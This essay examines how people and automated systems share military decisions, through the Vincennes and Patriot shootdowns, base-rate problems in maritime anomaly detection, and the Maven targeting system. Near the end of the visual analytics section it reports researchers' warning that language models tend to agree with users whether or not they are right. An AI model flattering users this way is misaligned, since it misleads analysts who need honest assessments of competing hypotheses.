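Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the Vincennes as an example of how algorithm aversion can cause harm. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's investigation does not support the claim. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this still required human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

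Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and using a Mode III code, as an airliner would. But American forces had also seen Iranian military aircraft use Mode III and fly along commercial routes, so the data could not establish whether this aircraft was civilian or military. Operators had entered the only identities in the system, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then F-14. Aegis never displayed an "airliner" identification that the crew could have rejected.

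Algorithm aversion does not describe the crew's behaviour very well either. The false identification began with too much faith in one machine reading, the Mode II code, from an indicator whose weakness the supervisor had overlooked. Later the crew relied on automation too little, neglecting better readings from the same ship. Both errors happened in a span of about four minutes.

The evidence does support a narrower version of the claim. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data for tactical information. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Two of its crew judged the track to be a regular civilian flight, and its captain decided it was no threat. He considered its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. However, his task was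 easier because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for him.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have changed the decision, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he needed to rule out a link with the gunboats. Crowe's point is serious, but it also means that an airliner had to prove it was not a threat by answering radio calls its pilot had probably not been listening for.

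### How Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. To classify an object detected by radar, its computer compares the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. In Iraq in March 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

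Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The RAF's board of inquiry traced the false classification to Patriot's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming down to land met them. The board thought that criteria based on the threat from Iraq should have been much tighter.

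The lack of a transponder reply was one of the criteria, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder looked more like a missile. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave the crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this had made the accident more likely, but it is hard to tell by how much, because a transponder without power might not have answered in any mode.

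The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

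The Register (2004) quoted a description of the Americans as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions". The board found, however, that the crew were fully trained, but that their training did not suit the situation they faced that night. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and gave little attention to those specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

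### An order to get ready

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to recheck targets before it fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but could not fire at it.

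On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

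The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Training would help someone who did not know, but for someone who forgot, a warning that readying the launchers would fire them, or a separate command to fire, would work better. The standby arrangement included neither, and it made the commanders' second look depend on one person remembering how two settings interacted.

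An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight of these engagements as definite successes and one as probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

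Patriot's error rate was very low per sortie but high per engagement. Its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. They carried out only eleven engagements in all, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. That percentage comes from a small sample, and nobody could have known it when the war began. Still, a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are false, which can't be learned from the rate per sortie. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a rare error can account for a large share of the alarms.

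The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's way of operating was a poor match for those conditions. It was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software, as they would have to under a heavy missile attack. The board also found that Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between air-defence systems were weak, and a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended repairing Mode IV, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over the system's main actions.

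A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch might have been an acceptable risk. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft, where classification mistakes were much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators also had few opportunities to influence the computer's decisions in automatic mode.

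When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use its automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came away very confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote an unpublished paper on the subject, but his warnings had no effect. After the 2003 accidents, the Army asked his laboratory to study what had gone wrong. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon by hand.

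### Which failures knowledge could have prevented

On the Vincennes, it would have helped most if the identification supervisor had remembered that one indicator was still receiving signals from Bandar Abbas. He could then have moved it and queried the aircraft again before announcing an F-14. Crowe doubted that this would have saved the airliner, because an attacking fighter could also send a Mode III code or none at all. The aircraft would therefore have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile". If he was right, the presumption of hostility mattered more than the misreading.

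The crew's recent experience supported that presumption. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. But the crews had challenged aircraft that worried them, so these aircraft were a poor sample of the traffic. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre alone. A crew that judged by its own challenges would have greatly underestimated how often it was likely to meet an airliner.

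Other failures on the ship had little to do with what people knew. The adviser was an experienced air-defence officer and presumably knew how to read altitude from his console, but he did not look. Showing the altitude on the large screen would have helped him more than more instruction on Aegis. Fogarty recommended giving crews that option and looking for a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also suggested missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. The Vincennes had missed two of the usual exercises for ships bound for the Gulf because it deployed early, though Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained for its mission.

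Two facts about Patriot's limits could have changed the battery crew's decision to fire on the Tornado. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land, and friendly transponders often failed to answer. A crew who knew both would have had reason to wait a few seconds for the flight path to change. But their orders and training were to engage early, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. It would be unfair to expect them to overrule that doctrine on their own in the middle of the night. Their superiors could have tightened the criteria, or barred the battery from firing in self-defence until its communications equipment arrived.

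Some people in the armed forces already knew some of this. Exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode IV, and the Army had warned against automatic mode in its early guidance. But crews still learned the same response to a missile symbol.

More human control, as the Defense Science Board wanted, would not have fully solved the problem. Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too fast for people to run by hand, so the Army could not return every decision to the operator. It also had to keep operators alert in a job that Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's study, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

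## Visual analytics in maritime surveillance

The Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, but the large screens in front of its senior officers did not show it. In visual analytics, developers design the automated analysis and an interactive display together, so that a person can question a result as well as see it.

The term "visual analytics" dates from the mid-2000s. In 2004 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, set up a research centre for the subject under the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security (Wong, Rose and colleagues, *Walking the Path*, 2006). A year later the centre led a panel from universities, industry and government that wrote a research agenda, *Illuminating the Path* (Cook and Thomas, 2005). The agenda defines the field as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces".

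That definition could cover almost any good chart. *Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from the European research project VisMaster, proposes a narrower one that requires both automated analysis and interactive visualisation. A map that only plots ships' positions would not qualify, and neither would a program that emails the coastguard a list of suspicious ships.

A watch officer in a coastal operations centre may have thousands of ships on her map, nearly all of them on lawful business. A few may be smuggling, fishing illegally or loitering over an undersea cable. She can't watch them all, and a computer can't tell her why a ship has stopped, so maritime surveillance has a use for both human judgement and computer analysis. In Canada, an analysis of the work of regional military and marine security centres suggested that visual analytics could help them detect threats. *Maritime visual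 analytics prototype* (Lavigne, 2014) describes the software that followed. It combined vessel tracks with information about things other than movement, a category that would include a ship's owner or last port.

### Analysing before drawing the map

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave designers a rule for exploring data on a screen: "Overview first, zoom/filter, details on demand". This works well for a harbour with forty ships, but with 10,000 the icons cover one another and the officer cannot tell where to zoom. VisMaster notes more generally that an overview of a large dataset tends to lose the interesting patterns.

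The chapter therefore extends the rule to "Analyse first, show the important, zoom/filter, analyse further, details on demand", a sequence usually credited to the German computer scientist Daniel Keim. In the operations centre, the software would first compare every ship with normal traffic and highlight the few dozen that differ most. The officer might then narrow the map to tankers within 20 miles of a cable. If one of the tankers has stopped, she could ask the software which other ships have come close to it in the past month. Finally, she could read the tanker's original position reports herself.

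The new order has a drawback, because the software selects what is important before the officer has seen anything. If it gives a smuggler's ship a low score, the officer may never look at that part of the sea. The later steps protect against this if she also uses them to look at ships the software did not highlight.

VisMaster describes visual analytics as a loop between the data, the models that software builds from them, the display and the user. The officer can change a model's settings or choose a different algorithm and see how the map changes. If forty alarms disappear when she moves one setting slightly, she learns that those alarms depended heavily on that setting. VisMaster argues that this back-and-forth reveals misleading results early. It also requires users to have the software test any pattern they spot by eye, such as a ring of ships around an oil platform, since people readily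 see shapes in random dots.

Analysts also work in a loop, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card modelled in 2005 from the work of intelligence analysts. In foraging, the analyst searches for information, filters it and collects what looks relevant. In sensemaking, she fits the pieces into an explanation and tests it. She uses each explanation to decide what to look for next. If the tanker has engine trouble, it should be drifting with the current, and its crew has probably called for help. If it is secretly passing oil to another ship, a second vessel should be alongside for several hours. She goes back to the data to check which happened, and may form a third explanation.

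Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues (2026) start from this model in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper published by NATO's Science and Technology Organization. Its seven authors include a researcher at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. They focus on work between manual control and full automation, where a person and a machine analyse the data together, exchanging information through the display, and the person keeps the authority to decide. The paper sets out a framework and a research programme but reports no test of either.

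### From position reports to an anomaly score

Most large merchant ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is under way. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals. Because AIS was designed to prevent collisions, it relies on the honesty of those on board, who can switch the transmitter off and who enter some of the details themselves.

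*Platform for exploiting spatio temporal maritime data* (2025) describes the phases of processing that the reports go through before they reach a map. Software removes noise, standardises the records and deals with missing or wrong entries. It then reconstructs the ships' paths, looks for anomalies and predicts what vessels will do. Visualisation and decision support come last, so what the officer sees depends on many earlier choices.

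Some choices about how to clean data can remove evidence an analyst needs. A cleaning program might delete any report that implies a cargo ship moved at 60 knots, because such reports are usually garbled. But a sudden jump in position can also mean that someone is deliberately broadcasting false positions. If the program drops those reports without telling the analyst, the track on the map becomes smooth and the ship looks more ordinary than it is. It would be safer to keep the reports removed from the track and show how many there were.

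Radar can detect ships that don't broadcast, but the picture it gives operators relies partly on estimates. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021), a master's thesis written with the Swedish defence company Saab, explains how this works on a surveillance aircraft. The radar produces "plots", dots that mark where something may be, and software has to separate real targets from waves, terrain and birds. The software then estimates which plots came from the same target and joins them into a "track" with a speed and direction, which the operator sees as an icon. When two small boats pass close together in the dark, the software may join the wrong plots and swap the boats' tracks, without either icon looking any less certain.

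Next, the software needs a model of normal traffic. One simple method divides the sea into squares and records how ships usually behave in each. Take an invented square in a shipping lane where cargo ships average 12 knots, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 2 knots. The anomaly score can be the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

score = |speed − average speed| ÷ standard deviation

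A cargo ship travelling at 4 knots is 8 knots below the average, so it scores 4, which is high. Real systems combine speed with many other features, including course, distance from the lane and time spent stationary.

The score depends on which ships the software uses for comparison. If fishing boats in the same square average 5 knots with a standard deviation of 3, a fishing boat doing 4 knots scores only 0.33. The ship's type comes from its own broadcast, so a smuggler could lower his score from 4 to 0.33 by calling his ship a fishing boat. Officers who see only a green icon have no reason to check the claimed type against a photograph or a register unless they know that the score depends on it.

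VisMaster notes that analysts may need to look for some patterns over a day and others over a year. A model built from winter traffic will rate summer yachts as highly unusual, which is another example of context shift. Because the model measures only how unusual a ship is, it will flag a freighter with a broken engine but miss a smuggler who keeps to the shipping lane at 12 knots.

### Nine real alarms out of 209

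Suppose the software turns these scores into alarms at a centre that tracks 10,000 ships, of which 10 are suspicious. If it flags 90% of the suspicious ships and 2% of the innocent ones, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, and misses one suspicious ship. Roughly one alarm in 23 is correct.

The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, gives the same answer. The probability that a flagged ship is suspicious is

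(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 4.3%

The 0.001 in the formula is the base rate, the share of all ships that are suspicious. It lowers the result so much because there are 999 innocent ships for every suspicious one, and 2% of 999 is about 20 ships. Patriot's crews faced the same difficulty in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

The figures that a vendor would normally quote don't show this. The detection rate is 90%, which an officer could easily misread as a 90% chance that a flagged ship is suspicious. The detector is also right about 98% of all ships, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of them.

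The alarms are still useful. A ship has a one in 1,000 chance of being suspicious before an alarm and a one in 23 chance after one. That is a good reason to open its track or call it on the radio, but a poor reason to board it and a terrible reason to fire at it. So the display should show the one in 23 chance next to the alarm, where the officer will see it when she chooses what to do.

She also needs to know how many alarms she has time to check. If it takes 15 minutes to examine an alarm properly, 209 alarms take 52 hours. A stricter setting would shorten the list but miss more suspicious ships. The table adds two invented settings, one that catches 70% of suspicious ships and flags 0.3% of innocent ones, and another that catches 50% and flags 0.05%.

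| Setting | Real alarms | False alarms | Suspicious ships missed | Time to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 200 | 1 | 52 hours |
| Medium | 7 | 30 | 3 | 9 hours |
| Strict | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 hours |

An officer can examine 32 alarms in an eight-hour shift. If she picks them at random from the loose list, she will find between one and two suspicious ships on average. If she takes 32 of the 37 alarms on the medium list, she will find about six, even though the loose setting has the higher detection rate.

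A slider on the screen could let the user choose the alarm setting, but a slider alone would be dangerous. Moving it towards "strict" leaves fewer, more reliable alarms on the map, so the change looks like an improvement, even though the number of missed ships has risen from one to five. The user cannot see that increase unless the display also shows an estimate of missed ships.

The estimate is difficult because nobody knows how many suspicious ships there are. If there were two, the detector would raise about 202 alarms, and roughly one in 112 would be real. If there were fifty, it would raise about 244, and more than one in six would be real. The officer cannot work out the base rate by counting alarms, because the number of alarms rises by only about a fifth while the chance that each one is real rises about twentyfold.

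The centre could learn how often its alarms are real by recording the result of each check for a few months. It would learn much less about the ships it missed. If staff examined 100 unflagged ships at random, they would have only about a 1% chance of including the one smuggler the detector missed. The 90% detection rate therefore has to come from past cases in which someone discovered the smuggling by other means, and there may be few of those. If the detector caught 18 of 20 known smugglers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The display should give this range, or at least the number of cases.

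Further analysis can shrink the list. For example, a second check based on ownership records might keep 80% of the real alarms and clear 90% of the false ones. About 7 real alarms and 20 false ones would remain, so roughly one in four would be real. This estimate holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check also relies on the ship's AIS reports, both will often wrongly flag the same fishing boat, and their agreement will give the officer less evidence than it seems to.

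### What a tidy map hides

To notice that problem, she has to know where each piece of evidence came from, which researchers call its provenance. Suppose a neighbouring navy reports a tanker at a certain position and the centre's own AIS feed agrees. The match is reassuring if the navy saw the tanker from a patrol boat, but it adds no evidence if the navy read the same AIS signal. If both reports appear as identical icons, she can't tell which happened. On a common operating picture, the error can spread when one headquarters copies an icon from another and a third mistakes the two icons for independent reports.

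Lavigne and colleagues describe a similar weakness in computer security. AI tools that look for intrusions often raise alerts that show only the detected sign of trouble, without the context an analyst needs to understand it. The researchers want analysts to be able to go from an alert to its details and trace where the data came from. For the tanker, this would mean that one click on the icon opened the original reports, with the time and source of each and a note of anything the software had filled in.

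VisMaster warns that data about place and time are often incomplete or interpolated, meaning that a program has estimated the missing values from those on either side. Sometimes the data also come from different times or rest on different assumptions. A map can show all of these data in the same crisp style, whether they were measured or estimated.

A ship with a top speed of 12 knots stops sending a signal at one o'clock in the morning and reappears at four, 18 nautical miles away. Most maps would join the two points with a straight line. At top speed the ship would need only an hour and a half to sail that line, which leaves another hour and a half unexplained. It could have gone more than 15 nautical miles off the line and come back, or stopped to meet another vessel. A dashed line labelled "no reports for 3 hours" would alert the officer to the gap, and a shaded area could show everywhere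 the ship might have been.

She would then want to know why the signal stopped. Crews do switch off their transmitters to avoid notice, but a ship may also sail out of range of the coastal stations, or a receiver may break down. If thirty nearby ships went silent at the same moment, the receiver is probably at fault, but if the others kept transmitting, the cause is more likely specific to this ship. A display that shows sensor coverage hour by hour would let her make this comparison in seconds. Without it, she could not tell whether an empty patch of sea had no ships in it or no working sensor covering it.

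Old data can mislead an officer even when no data is missing. If a position report is 40 minutes old, a ship travelling at 12 knots could be anywhere within 8 nautical miles of its icon, an area of about 200 square nautical miles. The display can draw that area as a growing circle or fade the icon as the report ages. If it does neither, the officer may send a patrol boat to empty water or, worse, to the wrong ship.

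Drawing growing uncertainty circles around 10,000 ships would make the map unreadable. Designers have good reason to simplify maps, because an officer who can't find the alarms gains nothing from knowing how uncertain they are. The sensible compromise is to show uncertainty only where it could change a decision. A flagged tanker that the coastguard is about to visit needs a circle, as does any ship close enough to be mistaken for it, but an innocent ferry doesn't.

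Filters need the same care. An officer who hides fishing boats to see the tankers better may go off shift without restoring them, leaving her replacement with a display that shows less traffic than there is. A permanent line on the screen showing how many ships are hidden, and by what rule, would prevent this. The supervisor on the Vincennes made a similar mistake when he forgot to move his transponder indicator.

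Lavigne and colleagues propose that designers of security displays begin by asking what information they need to show, what the user is looking for, what she wants to achieve and what conclusions she can draw. The last question deserves the most attention in maritime surveillance. An officer can conclude from a map of anomaly scores only that a ship is behaving unusually compared with others of its declared type, but most people who see a red icon will conclude more than that.

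### Trust and better decisions

A display that clearly communicates a system's uncertainty and reliability should often lower users' confidence in its results. Lavigne and colleagues recommend such displays, but they expect the result to be "increasing human confidence in the system results and building trust". An officer who learns that 22 out of 23 alarms are false ought to have less confidence in the next alarm than she did before. If her confidence rises because the display disclosed the false alarms, the display has made matters worse.

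The paper recognises that trust can be misplaced. It refers to reducing "trust misalignment" and says that a system should deserve the trust it gets. Yet it also claims that a better understanding of how detection tools work leads to higher confidence, as though that understanding would never give users reason to trust the tools less.

Explanations raise a similar difficulty. Lavigne and colleagues suggest showing users which data sources the software prioritized, what patterns it found and how it reached its conclusion, so that they can judge whether the output is valid. This would help an officer catch some errors. If the explanation for an alarm is "cargo ship moving at 4 knots" and the photograph shows a trawler, she can dismiss it. But many false alarms have true explanations. "This vessel stopped for three hours near a cable" could describe either a saboteur or a crew repairing an engine.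 To judge that alarm, she also needs to know how many ships stopped there for three hours last year and how many of them turned out to be a threat.

An explanation may nonetheless make the alarm more persuasive, because a reason feels like evidence. Chatbots could add to this effect. Lavigne and colleagues warn that language models tend to agree with users whether or not the users are right, which is dangerous in intelligence work, where analysts need to weigh competing hypotheses. If an officer asks such a system why the tanker is smuggling, instead of whether it is, she may get a fluent list of reasons even if it isn't.

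Lavigne reported that a "user jury" of sixteen assessed the Canadian maritime prototype's potential for operational use. Such a jury is a good way to find out whether a tool suits the job, and its members will spot problems that a laboratory would miss. But researchers need experiments using cases with known answers to learn whether the tool leads people to accept the right alarms and reject the wrong ones.

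In a hypothetical trial, three groups of officers each judge the same 100 alarms, of which 20 are real. The first group sees a plain map, the second sees the same map with the age and source of the data, and the third sees the plain map with a written explanation for each alarm.

| Display | Real alarms accepted (of 20) | False alarms accepted (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 16 | 44 |
| Map with age and source | 16 | 24 |
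| Map with explanations | 18 | 57 |

The group with explanations accepts the most alarms, 75 out of 100, and would probably report the greatest trust in the software. It catches two more real threats than the plain-map group but also accepts thirteen more false alarms. The group that sees age and source accepts only 40 alarms, including all the real ones that the plain-map group caught. Its reliance is better calibrated, although its display might rank last in a questionnaire about trust. These figures are made up and don't show which display would work best in practice. They illustrate why researchers must count real and false alarms separately, and why a rise in trust is not a good result by itself.

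Such a trial should also resemble the job. In this one, a fifth of the alarms are real, compared with one in 23 at the centre. Officers who practise on it may come to expect a threat every few minutes, though they will meet one far less often at work. VisMaster calls visual analytics very difficult to evaluate in any case, because the work is exploratory and the users, data and tasks vary so much. A display that helps an experienced analyst on a calm afternoon could well overload a newcomer at night.

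Lavigne and colleagues doubt that either users or developers can monitor AI on their own. Users want tools they can simply rely on, and the paper calls explanations "often only a necessary crutch" for them. It accepts, however, that the ability to question the software could save lives in high-stakes decisions. Developers often do not know where their product will be used, and secrecy rules may prevent anyone from telling them. The paper therefore proposes that a central team monitor AI components, as security operations centres already do for computer networks. The team would look for attacks and for gradual changes in the incoming data, and could restore an earlier version of a model or have the model retrained.

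Having a team follow the detector's figures from every shift would suit maritime surveillance. If a new fishing season doubled the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, there would be about 400 false alarms instead of 200, and only one alarm in 45 would be real, not the one in 23 shown on the officer's screen. An officer working alone might put the extra alarms down to a busy night, but the team could see that the model no longer fitted the traffic and correct the figure on her screen before she relied on it again.

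## The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the main American decision support system, does for targeting much of what the coastal operations centre's software did for ships. It combines many sources on one map, marks objects that may matter and lets the user investigate them. It also lets the user order a strike from the same screen. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

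### From drone video to a programme of record

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes drones that recorded around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

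Cukor's team started with computer vision that labelled people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the military was using it in Iraq and Syria and at an airbase in Somalia by December 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The company had described the work as non-offensive, but Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, says in an interview reposted by TechYes that the military intended the software for targeting.

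Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the map-based software through which users see the data and act on it. The computer vision models are a separate product, now run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and known as NGA Maven. According to Breaking Defense (2025), NGA Maven analyses imagery, while the Maven Smart System combines intelligence of every kind. People often call both "Maven", which causes confusion about how well each performs. A figure for correct identification normally describes the vision models, while a claim about needing fewer staff describes the whole system.

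The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and developers changed it again. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them.

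A five-year contract awarded in May 2024 was to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. The department then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The Pentagon also uses the software for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). NATO has its own version, which it says reached full technical operational capability in June (NATO, 2026).

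On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, on any network the user may access. Until then, only certain commands could use it, and only on one classified network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Corps has put training materials on a secure website and encouraged each command to choose someone to lead the adoption. It said an implementation plan would follow separately.

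Those arrangements are much lighter than the examinations and unit certificates that Probasco and colleagues proposed in 2025 for systems involved in lethal decisions. Many marines will never use Maven for anything lethal, because the Corps also uses it to file routine situation reports. Filing a report doesn't require a targeter's training, so open access is defensible if commands set different standards for clerks and targeters.

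### From a sensor to a strike

Public demonstrations and officials' accounts give a general idea of how the Maven Smart System would process information about an enemy missile launcher parked under some trees.

1. **Intake.** Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. They can include drone video, satellite images, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors have their own data formats, which the software has to reconcile.
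2. **Fusion.** A drone may have filmed the launcher while a satellite's radar picked up something metallic in the same place. The software brings the two together. Analysts used to compare the outputs of separate systems, sometimes on printouts from terminals in different rooms.
3. **Detection.** A computer vision model draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. An analyst can confirm the label or correct it.
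4. **Display.** The launcher appears on a shared map with friendly forces and other information about the area.
5. **Nomination.** An analyst selects the launcher as a possible target. The staff then has to confirm what and where it is, decide whether it is a lawful target and rank it against the others.
6. **Matching.** An algorithm ranks the aircraft or batteries that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
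7. **Approval.** The request goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, a user can send the order from the same screen, watch the result and store the damage assessment.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Combining the systems removes copying errors and saves a lot of time. But each person who retyped a set of coordinates also had a chance to notice something odd. If the launcher is really a water tanker, the software can still rank the weapons perfectly, and the commander receives a well-prepared plan based on a wrong label.

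The map also varies from user to user. Probasco explains that the system can restrict data and change the interface according to a person's role and security clearance. This lets allies work on the same platform without seeing all the classified data. But one officer may know that the launcher's label rests on an intercepted call, while another sees only the symbol and has less information with which to challenge the label.

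### What language models added

In late 2024 Palantir began connecting Maven to Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Computer vision can detect a launcher in a picture, while a language model lets a user ask in ordinary English where similar vehicles have parked over the past month. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models could process thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

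Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the software could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Military Times, the software also drafted a legal justification for each strike. A draft could save a lawyer time, but if the target is mislabeled, the draft will justify a strike on something that isn't there.

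Users can also build their own tools. During the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 in the first two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. They were told to produce a first working version within 24 hours. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. The figures come from a single official, and nobody has independently verified them.

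About half of those tools were still in use in the autumn. A day is enough to find out whether a summary reads well, but hardly enough to learn how often it leaves out a delayed aircraft or which kinds of report the tool misreads. That risk may be acceptable for a cargo summary, because someone will notice when the aircraft fails to arrive, but the same speed would be much harder to defend in a tool that ranks targets.

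Maven's language model may also change. Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them would run in Maven. Targeters who have learned when to doubt Claude will have to learn when to doubt its replacement.

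### Twenty people and 5,000 targets

The most quoted claim about Maven compares staff numbers. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS repeats the comparison as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. NGA's director said in May 2025 that the smaller cell had matched and even exceeded the earlier one. All three accounts appear to describe the same result.

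Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises. The paper is about how the Army built Maven, and it does not define the "performance" that the two cells shared. It might be the number of targets handled in a day or the time from finding a target to firing at it, neither of which would account for mistakes. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and between the sensors and networks of 2023 and those of 2003.

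Some of the work once done by the other 1,980 people may have moved outside the targeting cell, so the reduction to 20 does not mean that one person now does the work of a hundred. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and people must label training images, maintain the data feeds and retrain the models. The smaller cell is still a remarkable change for an army that must move its headquarters often to avoid attack.

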